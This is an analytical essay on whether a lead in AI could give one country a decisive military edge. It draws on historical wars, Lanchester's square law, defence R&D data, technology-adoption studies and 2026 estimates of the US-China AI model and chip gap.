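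In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes the science of undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the science would have made a century's worth of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines was first deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life. This is an illustration about science rather than equipment.

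### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

The widest technological gap in any famous war was probably the one between Spain and the empires of Mexico and Peru. Aztec soldiers fought with wooden clubs edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass, and had no iron, horses or guns. People in Europe and the Middle East had been making iron weapons for more than 2,500 years. Hernán Cortés therefore had a longer lead in years than Amodei's Marines, and he should have had an easier time than them if the length of a lead decided wars by itself.

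Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few small cannon. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed several hundred Spaniards and many more of their allies in one night. He came back in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and at least 50 times as many soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that wanted to end Aztec rule. By then smallpox, which the Spanish had brought, had killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. The city fell after a siege of about eleven weeks.

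Spanish technology did matter in the siege. Cortés built 13 small ships armed with guns, and they controlled the lake around Tenochtitlan and cut off the city's food. But 900 men could not have taken the city alone with any weapons they might have carried.

In Peru the weapons had a more direct effect. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro's 168 men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the town square of Cajamarca, which he had entered because he did not think so few men were dangerous. They captured him and killed thousands of his mostly unarmed attendants without losing a Spaniard. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and many of the people he had defeated sided with the Spanish.

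The Incas did better when they chose where to fight. In 1536 their general Quizo Yupanqui destroyed several Spanish columns in mountain gorges, where his men rolled boulders onto riders who had no room to charge. He then attacked Lima, on the flat coast, and Spanish cavalry killed him. An independent Inca state held out in the forests until 1572.

### Steamships in China and machine guns in Sudan

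The gap was narrower in the First Opium War between Britain and China (1839–42), but weapons mattered more to the outcome. Chinese soldiers carried matchlock guns, bows and spears, and many of their cannon followed designs from the 1600s, so their weapons were perhaps 200 years behind. In 1840 Britain sent 16 warships, four armed steamers and about 4,000 soldiers, with more to follow, against an army that had some 800,000 men on paper. Fewer than 100 British servicemen died in battle, though disease killed several times that many on the island of Zhoushan alone. Chinese losses are uncertain but may have reached 20,000 killed and wounded.

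British sailing ships already controlled the open sea, but they could not easily fight their way up a river against wind and current. The iron steamer *Nemesis* could, and it could also get behind Chinese forts through shallow channels and tow larger warships into position. In 1842 the fleet went up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the canal that carried grain to Beijing, and the Chinese government soon accepted Britain's terms. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick's account of how steamships and quinine extended European armies' reach.

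Britain won with a handful of steamers because they solved the one problem that had kept its navy from reaching targets vital to the Chinese government. An AI lead might also work through a single capability, such as breaking into a rival's networks. Britain also asked for fairly little. It took Hong Kong, a large payment and access to five ports, but did not try to govern China.

The Battle of Omdurman, near Khartoum, is the closest historical match to Amodei's image. On 2 September 1898, about 52,000 soldiers of Sudan's ruler, the Khalifa, attacked an Anglo-Egyptian army half that size across an open plain in daylight. The army's commander, Herbert Kitchener, had modern rifles, 44 Maxim machine guns and about 80 artillery pieces, including those on his gunboats. Roughly 12,000 of the Khalifa's men died and 13,000 were wounded, compared with 48 dead and 382 wounded in Kitchener's army.

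The result was so one-sided partly because the Khalifa rejected advice to attack at night, when Kitchener's gunners could not have seen their targets. Twenty-one of the 48 deaths on Kitchener's side came in one charge, when the 21st Lancers gave up their advantage in firepower and rode with lances and swords into infantry hidden in a dry riverbed. Kitchener had also spent more than two years reaching the battlefield and had built a railway across the desert to bring up supplies and gunboats.

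### What beat the Iraqi army in 1991

The Gulf War is a better guide to a contest between industrial countries, because Iraq had thousands of tanks and had just fought an eight-year war with Iran. The American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them, fewer than one in 3,000. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) notes that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The best published forecast of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were off by a factor of more than ten.

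Aschenbrenner credited the coalition's easy win to technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes a dispute between "technocrats", who share this view, and a few theorists who think the coalition won so easily mainly because its troops had better training and skill. Biddle argued that neither side could explain why the coalition's losses were so low.

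He had several reasons to doubt that technology was enough. Six weeks of bombing left about 2,000 Iraqi tanks intact. The elite Republican Guard lost less than a quarter of its tanks to the bombing and fought back when coalition ground forces reached it. US Marines mostly drove M60A1 tanks, a 1960s design without the new sights, guns or armour of the army's M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s nearly always lost mock battles to a highly skilled American team that played the enemy with simulated Soviet T-72s.

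Skill alone did not keep losses that low either. The Israelis in 1967 and the British against Italy in North Africa in 1941 were also far more skilled than their opponents, but they suffered loss rates at least ten times higher.

Biddle argues that new technology greatly increased the losses the enemy suffered from its own mistakes. His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, which began in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. An American troop with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 and lost one to Iraqi fire.

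The Iraqis had made some elementary errors. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were easy to see on the flat desert and did not stop tank shells. Their forward observers also failed to warn the main force, which left many crews outside their tanks. Some thought the first explosions were another air raid and ran for shelter.

The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built a detailed computer simulation of this battle. Biddle used it to test how the 68 American armoured vehicles would have fared if the Iraqis had corrected these two errors or the Americans had lacked some of their technology.

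| American technology | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
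| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When the Iraqis made both errors, the two technologies cut American losses from 40 vehicles to 2. When the Iraqis made neither error, they lost about 30 vehicles and the Americans lost more, even with all their technology. Thermal sights work through a sandstorm, but they can't detect a tank that is below ground level. Biddle also tried a clumsier American attack, in which the vehicles arrived strung out instead of together, and American losses rose to more than 25 even though the Iraqis made both errors.

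These results come from a model of one battle, and the "neither error" case assumes very skilled defenders. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulated Iraqis performed as well as American troops in every respect except the errors he added. The case with neither error therefore matches two equally skilled forces, of which only the attackers have modern equipment. The attackers still suffered terrible losses.

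Biddle wrote the commentary to answer several critics, including Daryl Press, who thought that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough to win easily. Press pointed to a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at close range and still lost badly. Biddle replied that the Iraqis shot poorly there, with at least 76 T-72s scoring only between 4 and 11 hits, and that they still destroyed four M1A1s. He also said that Press was explaining only why the victory was lopsided, which is easier than explaining why coalition losses were lower than in any comparable war.

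Press may be right that skill alone would have routed the Iraqis. Israel won a lopsided victory in 1967 without any such lead in technology. This matters for Amodei's claim because, if Press is right, the Gulf War is poor evidence that a 25-year lead in technology can rout a competent army.

Biddle concluded that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change much less between equally skilled ones. AI complicates this because it can supply skill as well as weapons. Even with AI three years out of date, a lagging country's commander could learn to dig in his tanks and treat a silent observation post as a warning. That would prevent the crudest mistakes, which caused most of the damage in 1991. The leading country would use its AI to look for subtler ones, and Biddle's results suggest that the better an attacker's technology is, the fewer mistakes a defender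 can survive.

In *Winning Without Technological Advantage*, a study for the British defence ministry, Tollast and Watling (2026) examined how weaker sides have coped. One of the most reliable methods is to identify what the enemy's best system depends on and concentrate spending on disrupting that, instead of trying to match the system. But they think most such methods work only if the weaker side can hide what it is doing, so it must not fall too far behind in reconnaissance. That is a serious problem for a country behind in AI, since AI should be good at sorting through sensor data.

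### Winning battles and controlling countries

American forces in Vietnam had jet bombers, helicopters and sensors that their opponents could not match. Malkasian notes that American aircraft dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than they had on Germany, although precise laser-guided bombs arrived only near the end of the war. About 58,000 Americans died, compared with perhaps a million North Vietnamese and Viet Cong fighters. The United States withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

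In 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban in about two months. American troops then stayed in Afghanistan for almost 20 years, and about 2,400 of them died. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving.

In a LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues from these two wars and Iraq that being much more powerful than another country is not enough to subjugate it. He calls all three wars abject failures. That is too strong for Iraq, where the invasion permanently removed Saddam Hussein from power within weeks. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact. This is weak evidence, because India could easily take the island but chooses to leave its people alone. Mateusz partly concedes this by noting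 that nobody has much to gain from contact.

The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan mainly because Americans didn't think staying was worth the deaths and expense. If AI let an occupying country patrol with robots and read everyone's messages, that country would lose fewer soldiers and might be willing to stay much longer. But governing a hostile country the size of China would be a far larger task than either war. The Spanish were able to rule Mexico and Peru partly because they had many local allies and took over empires that already collected tribute.

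These wars are evidence against the idea that a lead in AI would bring complete domination. They are much weaker evidence against Amodei's picture of a lopsided battle, since American forces won most of their battles in both countries.

### How much quality makes up for numbers

The follower may also have more weapons. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of how quality trades off against numbers when both sides shoot from a distance. Suppose one side has A units and the other has B. Each unit on the first side destroys enemies at rate a, and each unit on the second at rate b. Then

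dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB², where A and B are the number of units on each side and a and b are their fighting quality per unit. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the fighting quality per unit to be equal, for example if its units hit three times as often and can take three times as many hits.

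Suppose 1,000 advanced drones fight 3,000 simple ones until one side has none left.

| Quality of each advanced drone | Result |
|---|---|
| The same | The simple drones win and lose about 170 |
| 4 times as good | The simple drones win and lose about 760 |
| 9 times as good | Both sides lose everything |
| 16 times as good | The advanced drones win with about 660 left |

This puts a country that leads in AI but has fewer factories at a disadvantage. If China made twice as many drones as the United States, each American drone would have to be four times as effective for the two sides to be evenly matched.

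The square law exaggerates the value of numbers when much of the larger force cannot reach the fight. In hand-to-hand combat only the front rank fights, so a force outnumbered three to one needs only about three times the quality to match its opponent. At Omdurman most of the Khalifa's soldiers never got close enough to do any harm. Applying the square law to the losses there makes each of Kitchener's soldiers about 90 times as effective as each of his opponents, but this was mainly because of range. Analysts have generally found that the law fits the records of large battles poorly.

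A modestly better weapon may not be worth much against a larger force unless it lets its owner attack from where the enemy cannot strike back. Machine guns and artillery made this possible at Omdurman, as did thermal sights at 73 Easting. An AI lead would be most dangerous if it produced a similar advantage, such as a way to find and hit targets from far beyond the range of the trailing country's sensors.

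### What defence research buys, in years

The gaps between most rich countries' armies are much smaller. *The Effect of Defence R&D on Military Equipment Quality* (Middleton, Bowns and colleagues, 2006) used public data to score the equipment of ten countries from 1971 to 2005, and compared the scores with each country's spending on defence research and development since 1951. Countries that spent more had better equipment, and quality was most closely related to spending 10 to 25 years earlier.

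A gap in equipment quality can also be measured in years, by how long ago the leader's equipment was only as good as the follower's is now. *Defence Output Measures* (2011) reports that from 1991 to 2001, American equipment was six years ahead of Britain's, seven years ahead of France's and twelve years ahead of Sweden's.

These leads are small relative to the difference in spending. According to *Defense innovation* (Bellais 2009), the United States spent about 15 times as much on defence research and development in 2006 as either Britain or France. Figures in *Defence Output Measures* put US spending at about 300 times Sweden's. If these ratios are typical, each tenfold increase in spending bought a lead of roughly five or six years. At that rate, a 25-year lead would require spending tens of thousands of times as much as the rival.

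That extrapolation is very rough. The spending figures are from later years than the equipment scores, although spending should come first. The four countries also sell each other weapons and share technology, which probably keeps the gaps small. Rich countries may have both larger research budgets and better factories, so the correlation does not show how much the research contributed. As *Defence Output Measures* notes, the results also leave out the skill of the troops, which mattered so much in Iraq.

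An AI workforce might also improve research in ways that a larger budget never did, because no budget would have let the Pentagon hire ten million engineers who were all better than the best it had. But the strongly diminishing returns resemble those Aschenbrenner himself expects in AI research.

The delay may matter more than the diminishing returns. If better research takes 10 to 25 years to show up in an army's equipment, a three-year lead in AI will end long before the army benefits. A country in a hurry could shorten the delay, because some of it comes from slow procurement and from keeping weapons for decades. New software can reach existing weapons much sooner. But for a new generation of aircraft or submarines, the leader would have to cut the delay by at least 70% to get the first benefits within three years.

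### The battles people remember

People choose Omdurman as an example because the result was so extreme. Taken alone, an earlier battle against the same Sudanese movement would suggest that machine guns were useless. In November 1883 the movement destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks, even though the army had modern rifles, German artillery and machine guns. Hicks's men were badly trained, short of water and lost, and nearly all of them died.

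Armies with worse weapons have sometimes won battles. Tollast and Watling cite Isandlwana in 1879, where 15,000 Zulus, most of them with spears, defeated more than 1,800 troops with British rifles and artillery. The Zulus later lost the war, and Tollast and Watling warn against building a strategy on such upsets, because the losing commander's mistakes often explain the result.

The wars with the widest gaps were also fought between societies that had developed separately for a very long time, or between one that had industrialised and one that had not. Rivals that trade with each other, spy on each other and study each other's weapons seldom have such wide gaps between them. When they fight, it can be hard to tell which has the better technology. Tollast and Watling write that historians still disagree about whether German or Allied ground forces had better weapons in Normandy in 1944. Allied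 soldiers dreaded the German MG42 machine gun, but a later technical comparison found it only marginally better than the British Bren gun, because the MG42's barrel overheated at the full rate of fire.

An army can also rout another with roughly equal technology. In 1940, many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than German ones, but Germany used its tanks better and defeated France in six weeks.

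If AI doubled the pace of military progress and new designs reached the troops at once, a three-year lead would equal six years of progress at the normal pace, which is about how far American equipment was ahead of Britain's in the 1990s. At four times the normal pace, the lead would equal twelve years, about how far American equipment was ahead of Sweden's. Nobody knows how much a gap of that size would matter in a war between two large, competent armies, because no past war provides a clean test.

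## How quickly rivals have adopted new technologies

Armies rarely adopt new technology immediately. A country's lead in using a technology equals its lead in inventing it, plus the time its rival takes to adopt it, minus the time the country itself takes. Suppose one country develops a new kind of AI three years before its rival. If both armies can put it to use within a month, the leader stays about three years ahead. If the leader's army takes 15 years and the follower's takes ten, the follower finishes two years earlier. Historians of technology mostly find long adoption times like these, which is why some political scientists think that inventing a technology first matters less than adopting it widely.

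### How America overtook Germany and Britain

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the larger gains from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, come later, when it spreads through the whole economy. Many scholars had thought that a country rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries. In his view, the country with the most engineers who can adapt the technology gains the most, even if the best scientists live elsewhere. He tested this theory on three industrial revolutions.

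The second, from about 1870 to 1914, shows the difference most clearly. Germany led in the industries that depended most on new science. Its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and by 1913 its scientists had won about a dozen Nobel Prizes, while Americans had won one. But the United States became the leading industrial power. By 1913 it made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than Germany and Britain together.

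Ding's explanation is that American industry made the widest use of machine tools and interchangeable parts, neither of which Americans had invented. A French gunsmith, Honoré Blanc, showed Thomas Jefferson musket locks with interchangeable parts in 1785, and British engineers built many of the first precision machine tools. American government armouries did not make fully interchangeable muskets in quantity until the 1840s. The methods spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and Ford started its moving assembly line in 1913, about 70 years after the armouries succeeded.

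The skills that mattered were fairly ordinary. American colleges, many of them founded with federal land grants after 1862, trained large numbers of practical mechanical engineers. Engineers also agreed on standard screws and other parts, which made it easier to use one factory's methods in another. Germany's technical universities did better research, but on Ding's account this helped less than having competent engineers in thousands of ordinary workshops.

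America had other advantages, including a bigger home market, cheap raw materials and high wages that made machines worth buying, so it is hard to tell how much of its rise came from its engineers. Ding's argument can also favour the leader. He thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy.

### Four decades of electrification

Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, had earlier applied the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021). Using electricity as their example, they argued that a general-purpose technology strengthens an army by improving many kinds of equipment a little and by making the country's factories more productive. Both effects take a long time, because armies need new skills, new organisations and other inventions to go with the technology.

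Useful dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. The share reached 55% by 1919. Most of the gain in productivity came only in the 1920s, after factory owners had stopped driving every machine from one central engine and given each machine its own motor.

Armed forces were about as slow to adopt new technologies. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy worldwide radio network. Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. Radar, which also grew out of Hertz's work, became important only in the Second World War.

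Even experts could not predict which uses would matter. Popular writers expected electric rays that would destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever" in 1904, the same year that Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

Russia's early success did not last, and Ding and Dafoe cite this as evidence that one clever application is not enough. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio, and captured 100,000 men. The Russian armed forces had pushed hard for electrification, but the country had no leading electrical companies, had few trained people, and imported critical parts. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's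 1910 level until 1930.

Russia was also poorer than Britain overall, which might explain the whole gap. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, a new weapon with few civilian uses, and found that Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines. This check is sensible but imperfect, because submarines ran partly on electricity and Russia depended on Germany for some of the engines.

Ding and Dafoe infer from this history that the largest military effects of AI may not come until around the 2050s, four decades after the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They expect the effects to come more from many improvements in communications, intelligence, logistics and manufacturing than from a few spectacular weapons. They acknowledge that adoption may be speeding up, and cite some evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity.

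War can also make adoption much faster. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. A government that believed its survival depended on AI would presumably adopt it before the 2050s.

Ding and Dafoe's theory predicts that a follower with a weak technology industry can lag in adoption for decades. By contrast, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom they quote, wrote in 2018 that AI might spread quickly between armies if military algorithms resemble commercial ones, which would narrow the gap between the United States and China. The two views are easier to reconcile for China than for most countries, because China has its own frontier AI companies and a huge number of engineers. In this respect, it looks much more like Britain in 1914 than like Russia.

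### What the Royal Navy did with the aircraft carrier

According to FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which summarises Horowitz's book of the same name, a country that wants to adopt a military innovation must be able to pay for it and to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Expensive innovations tend to favour rich countries, while those that require a lot of reorganisation can favour newer armed forces, which have fewer habits to give up.

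The aircraft carrier, one of Horowitz's cases, required both. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. A British mission then helped Japan train naval pilots, and Japan commissioned its first carrier in 1922. By December 1941, 23 years after *Argus* was completed, Japan could send six carriers and about 350 aircraft to attack Pearl Harbor, which no British fleet could have done.

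Britain fell behind Japan and the United States in carrier aviation partly because it lacked money, but it had also organised its naval aviation badly. It put naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. Most British admirals thought carriers should support the battleships by finding the enemy and slowing it down, while Japan and the United States learned to launch large numbers of aircraft together and use them as the main striking force.

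The US Navy had been slow to adopt radio for similar reasons. Ding and Dafoe report that it could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Without radio, captains made their own decisions when headquarters could not reach them. Commanders who fear that an AI system will overrule them or reveal their mistakes might be just as slow to use one.

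Organisation can also make up for a weapon's faults, as it did for Germany's tanks in 1940. The research centre CSET describes the German Blitzkrieg as a new way of using motor vehicles and radios.

### Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters

Some technologies have become harder to copy, even for a rich country that wants them badly. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to imitate the best weapon of the day. One was Germany's effort to copy the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every earlier battleship obsolete when it was commissioned in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design, but it still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British heavy shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3%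 of German ones.

China had a much harder time copying the American F-22, a stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China started in the late 1990s with far more help than Germany had. Chinese hackers stole some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. It spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. But when its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, the engines were underpowered and the aircraft was easier to detect than the F-22, especially from the side and rear.

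Gilli and Gilli think the reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s, and each can interfere with others. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Engineers learn how to avoid such faults through years of testing, and much of what they learn is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. This knowledge is also spread among thousands of people. Mauro Gilli added in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that stolen designs may be out of date and may leave out how to make certain materials.

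The United States has had trouble reproducing its own weapons technology. When it needed more of a material codenamed Fogbank to refurbish nuclear warheads, it found few records of how the material was made, and most of the experts had left. Making it again took about ten years and more than $90 million.

This evidence stops in early 2019. Since then, China has put Chinese engines in the J-20 and built hundreds of the aircraft, and in December 2024 two new tailless combat aircraft appeared over Chinese cities. A country that is behind can also buy weapons it can't copy. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) criticises Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade, and China bought 24 advanced Su-35 fighters from Russia after struggling to copy an earlier model. But even if the J-20 is now as good as the F-22, catching up took well over a decade.

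Unlike a copied jet engine, a stolen copy of an AI model works as well as the original. Stealing a model does not teach the thief how to train the next one, which takes experience of what fails and of how to keep thousands of chips working together. But researchers publish some of this knowledge and take the rest with them when they change jobs, and Chinese companies clearly have much of it already.

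Chips are more like engines, since the most advanced lithography machines have around 100,000 parts and only one company, ASML, sells them. If Gilli and Gilli are right, a lead in chips should last much longer than a lead in models. This fits Amodei's estimates of several years for chips and less than a year for models.

Their finding also supports Amodei's argument in one way. If a country used a three-year lead in AI to develop a much better engine or sensor, a rival might need a decade to copy it, even though its AI would have caught up long before. But the leader would first have to get the engine working, and its AI workers would start without the tacit knowledge that human engineers took decades to acquire. Nobody has written that knowledge down, so the AI workers would need test stands, prototypes and conversations with experienced machinists to learn it.

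Gilli and Gilli doubted that AI would help much with this kind of work, writing that it could add to human creativity and intuition but not replace them. That view looks dated after AI's original work in mathematics in 2026. If AI needs fewer tests than people do to find out why an engine fails, it would speed up the follower's development as well as the leader's.

### Three revolutions, one electrification, two weapons

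These studies use very small samples. If Ding's rule about industrial revolutions held only half the time, it would still have a one-in-eight chance of fitting all three cases. Ding and Dafoe study one general-purpose technology, and they say that one case does not generalise far. Gilli and Gilli compare two weapons, a century apart, and complexity is only one of many differences between a battleship in 1906 and a stealth fighter in 2017. All these scholars also knew how their cases had ended before they formed their theories.

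A single case can disprove a claim that something always happens. Tannenberg shows that a widely available technology does not always make armies equal, and the *Dreadnought* shows that a revolutionary weapon does not always give a lasting lead. Cases can also reveal causes that statistics would miss, such as naval captains' dislike of taking orders by radio. But they are not enough to predict how long armies will take to adopt AI. The estimate of the 2050s is based on one technology's timetable, and it would shift by a decade if the count began with the chatbots of the early 2020s.

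### If AI does the work of adoption

People who expect AI to be decisive have a good reply to this history, which is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Factory owners had to wait for enough electrical engineers to redesign their factories around electric power. But AI workers could write the software that connects a new model to an army's systems, work out new procedures and teach soldiers to follow them. Ding's theory strengthens this reply because it attributes the delay to a shortage of skilled people, and AI would supply those skills.

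Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that a government with a new military AI capability in "autonomous targeting, vulnerability discovery, or swarm coordination" could field it "in weeks, not years". All three are software, so an army that already has suitable equipment could start using them quickly.

Anthropic also concedes that having the best models is not enough. China could more than make up for slightly less intelligent models by using AI faster and more effectively in its economy and security services. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It is much harder to find out how widely Chinese units use the technology.

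Most companies were adopting AI slowly as of late 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, in which 27% did not use AI at all, 33% used it infrequently, 31% moderately and 7% significantly. The obstacle firms named most often was a lack of AI skills, followed by systems that did not work together. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said the effects of generative AI had not really begun to show in American productivity.

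Individuals have been quicker to start using AI. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, about three years after ChatGPT came out, whereas electric motors took more than 20 years to reach 5% of American factory power. But the share of people using AI had risen by 1.2 percentage points in six months, or 2.4 points a year, about as fast as electric motors spread between 1899 and 1919. The United States had the best models but ranked 24th in use, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

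These figures count people and firms that have tried AI, and most of the figures predate the agents of 2026, which need less skill from the user. Adoption has been much faster among experts working on software. At the leading AI companies, for example, AI already writes most of the code. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its Mythos model, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025.

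Armed forces have adopted AI quickly in some ways and slowly in others. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone video and other images, in April 2017, and its first algorithms reached analysts in the Middle East within eight months. By May 2025, eight years after it began, Maven had more than 20,000 users, equal to about 1.5% of America's active-duty troops and more than double the number in January. NATO bought a version in 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, and planned to start using it within another 30 days.

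The Pentagon has since tried to make such speed normal. In December 2025 it opened a website that offered commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff, and in January 2026 it ordered that the latest models be available to its forces within 30 days of their public release. This makes Anthropic's "weeks" believable for upgrading the model in a system that soldiers already use. Setting up such a system for the first time has taken years, because someone has to connect it to secret data, test it, decide who answers for its mistakes and persuade commanders to trust it. AI can do much of the connecting and testing, but people still have to approve its use.

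Both sides can do this slow work before powerful AI arrives. A follower that has already connected its drones, sensors and headquarters could install a powerful model soon after obtaining one, while a leader that has not would have few systems ready to use its better model. If US forces took a year longer than China's to put each new model to use, an eight-month lead in models would still leave the United States four months behind in the field. With a three-year lead, US forces would fall behind only if they were more than three years slower.

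## How large the American lead over China is now

The United States is three to eight months ahead of China in AI models and has about seven times as many AI chips. It may not be ahead in using AI. China is only a few months behind in models despite having far fewer chips, partly because Chinese companies obtain American chips, rent others abroad and learn from American models.

### Models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every top-scoring model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

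According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6. At that rate, the 7.4-point difference equals a little over six months.

The size of the gap is very uncertain. GPT-5.2's score could plausibly be anywhere from 149 to 157, and DeepSeek's from 141 to 147. At the extremes of these ranges, the gap could be as short as six weeks or as long as 14 months.

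The lag can also be measured by counting back to the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. The two methods give different answers when progress is uneven. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which are now mostly Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so the frontier must have been rising at about 24 points a year. When progress is that fast, a lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in scores.

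In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

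CAISI gave the models nine current tests and added results from older tests. It then used a statistical method to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability, so that it could compare models that took different tests. The size of the gap depends on the task, as some of the scores (in percent) show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 98.7 |
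| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The mathematics and science tests are now too easy to separate the models, but the gap is much wider on long, difficult tasks. CAISI keeps PortBench private, unlike the other four tests, so developers cannot have trained on it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

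A week after CAISI's report, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a front-end coding ranking by the evaluator Arena. Kimi K3 also outscored GPT-5.5, released in April, on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which would put it at most three months behind. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* gave a more cautious estimate, that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months.

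The results were again worse for China on the harder tests. CAISI and its British counterpart found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench. The higher estimates of the lag therefore seem more relevant to Amodei's argument, which is about long, difficult work. But all these tests date from July 2026 or earlier, and a single release from either country can change the gap by months.

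Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost closed, and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7%. Such percentages are consistent with a lag of several months, because seven months of progress on Epoch AI's scale is worth about 8 points on a score of around 150, or roughly 5%. Stanford HAI also warns that benchmarks are becoming less reliable.

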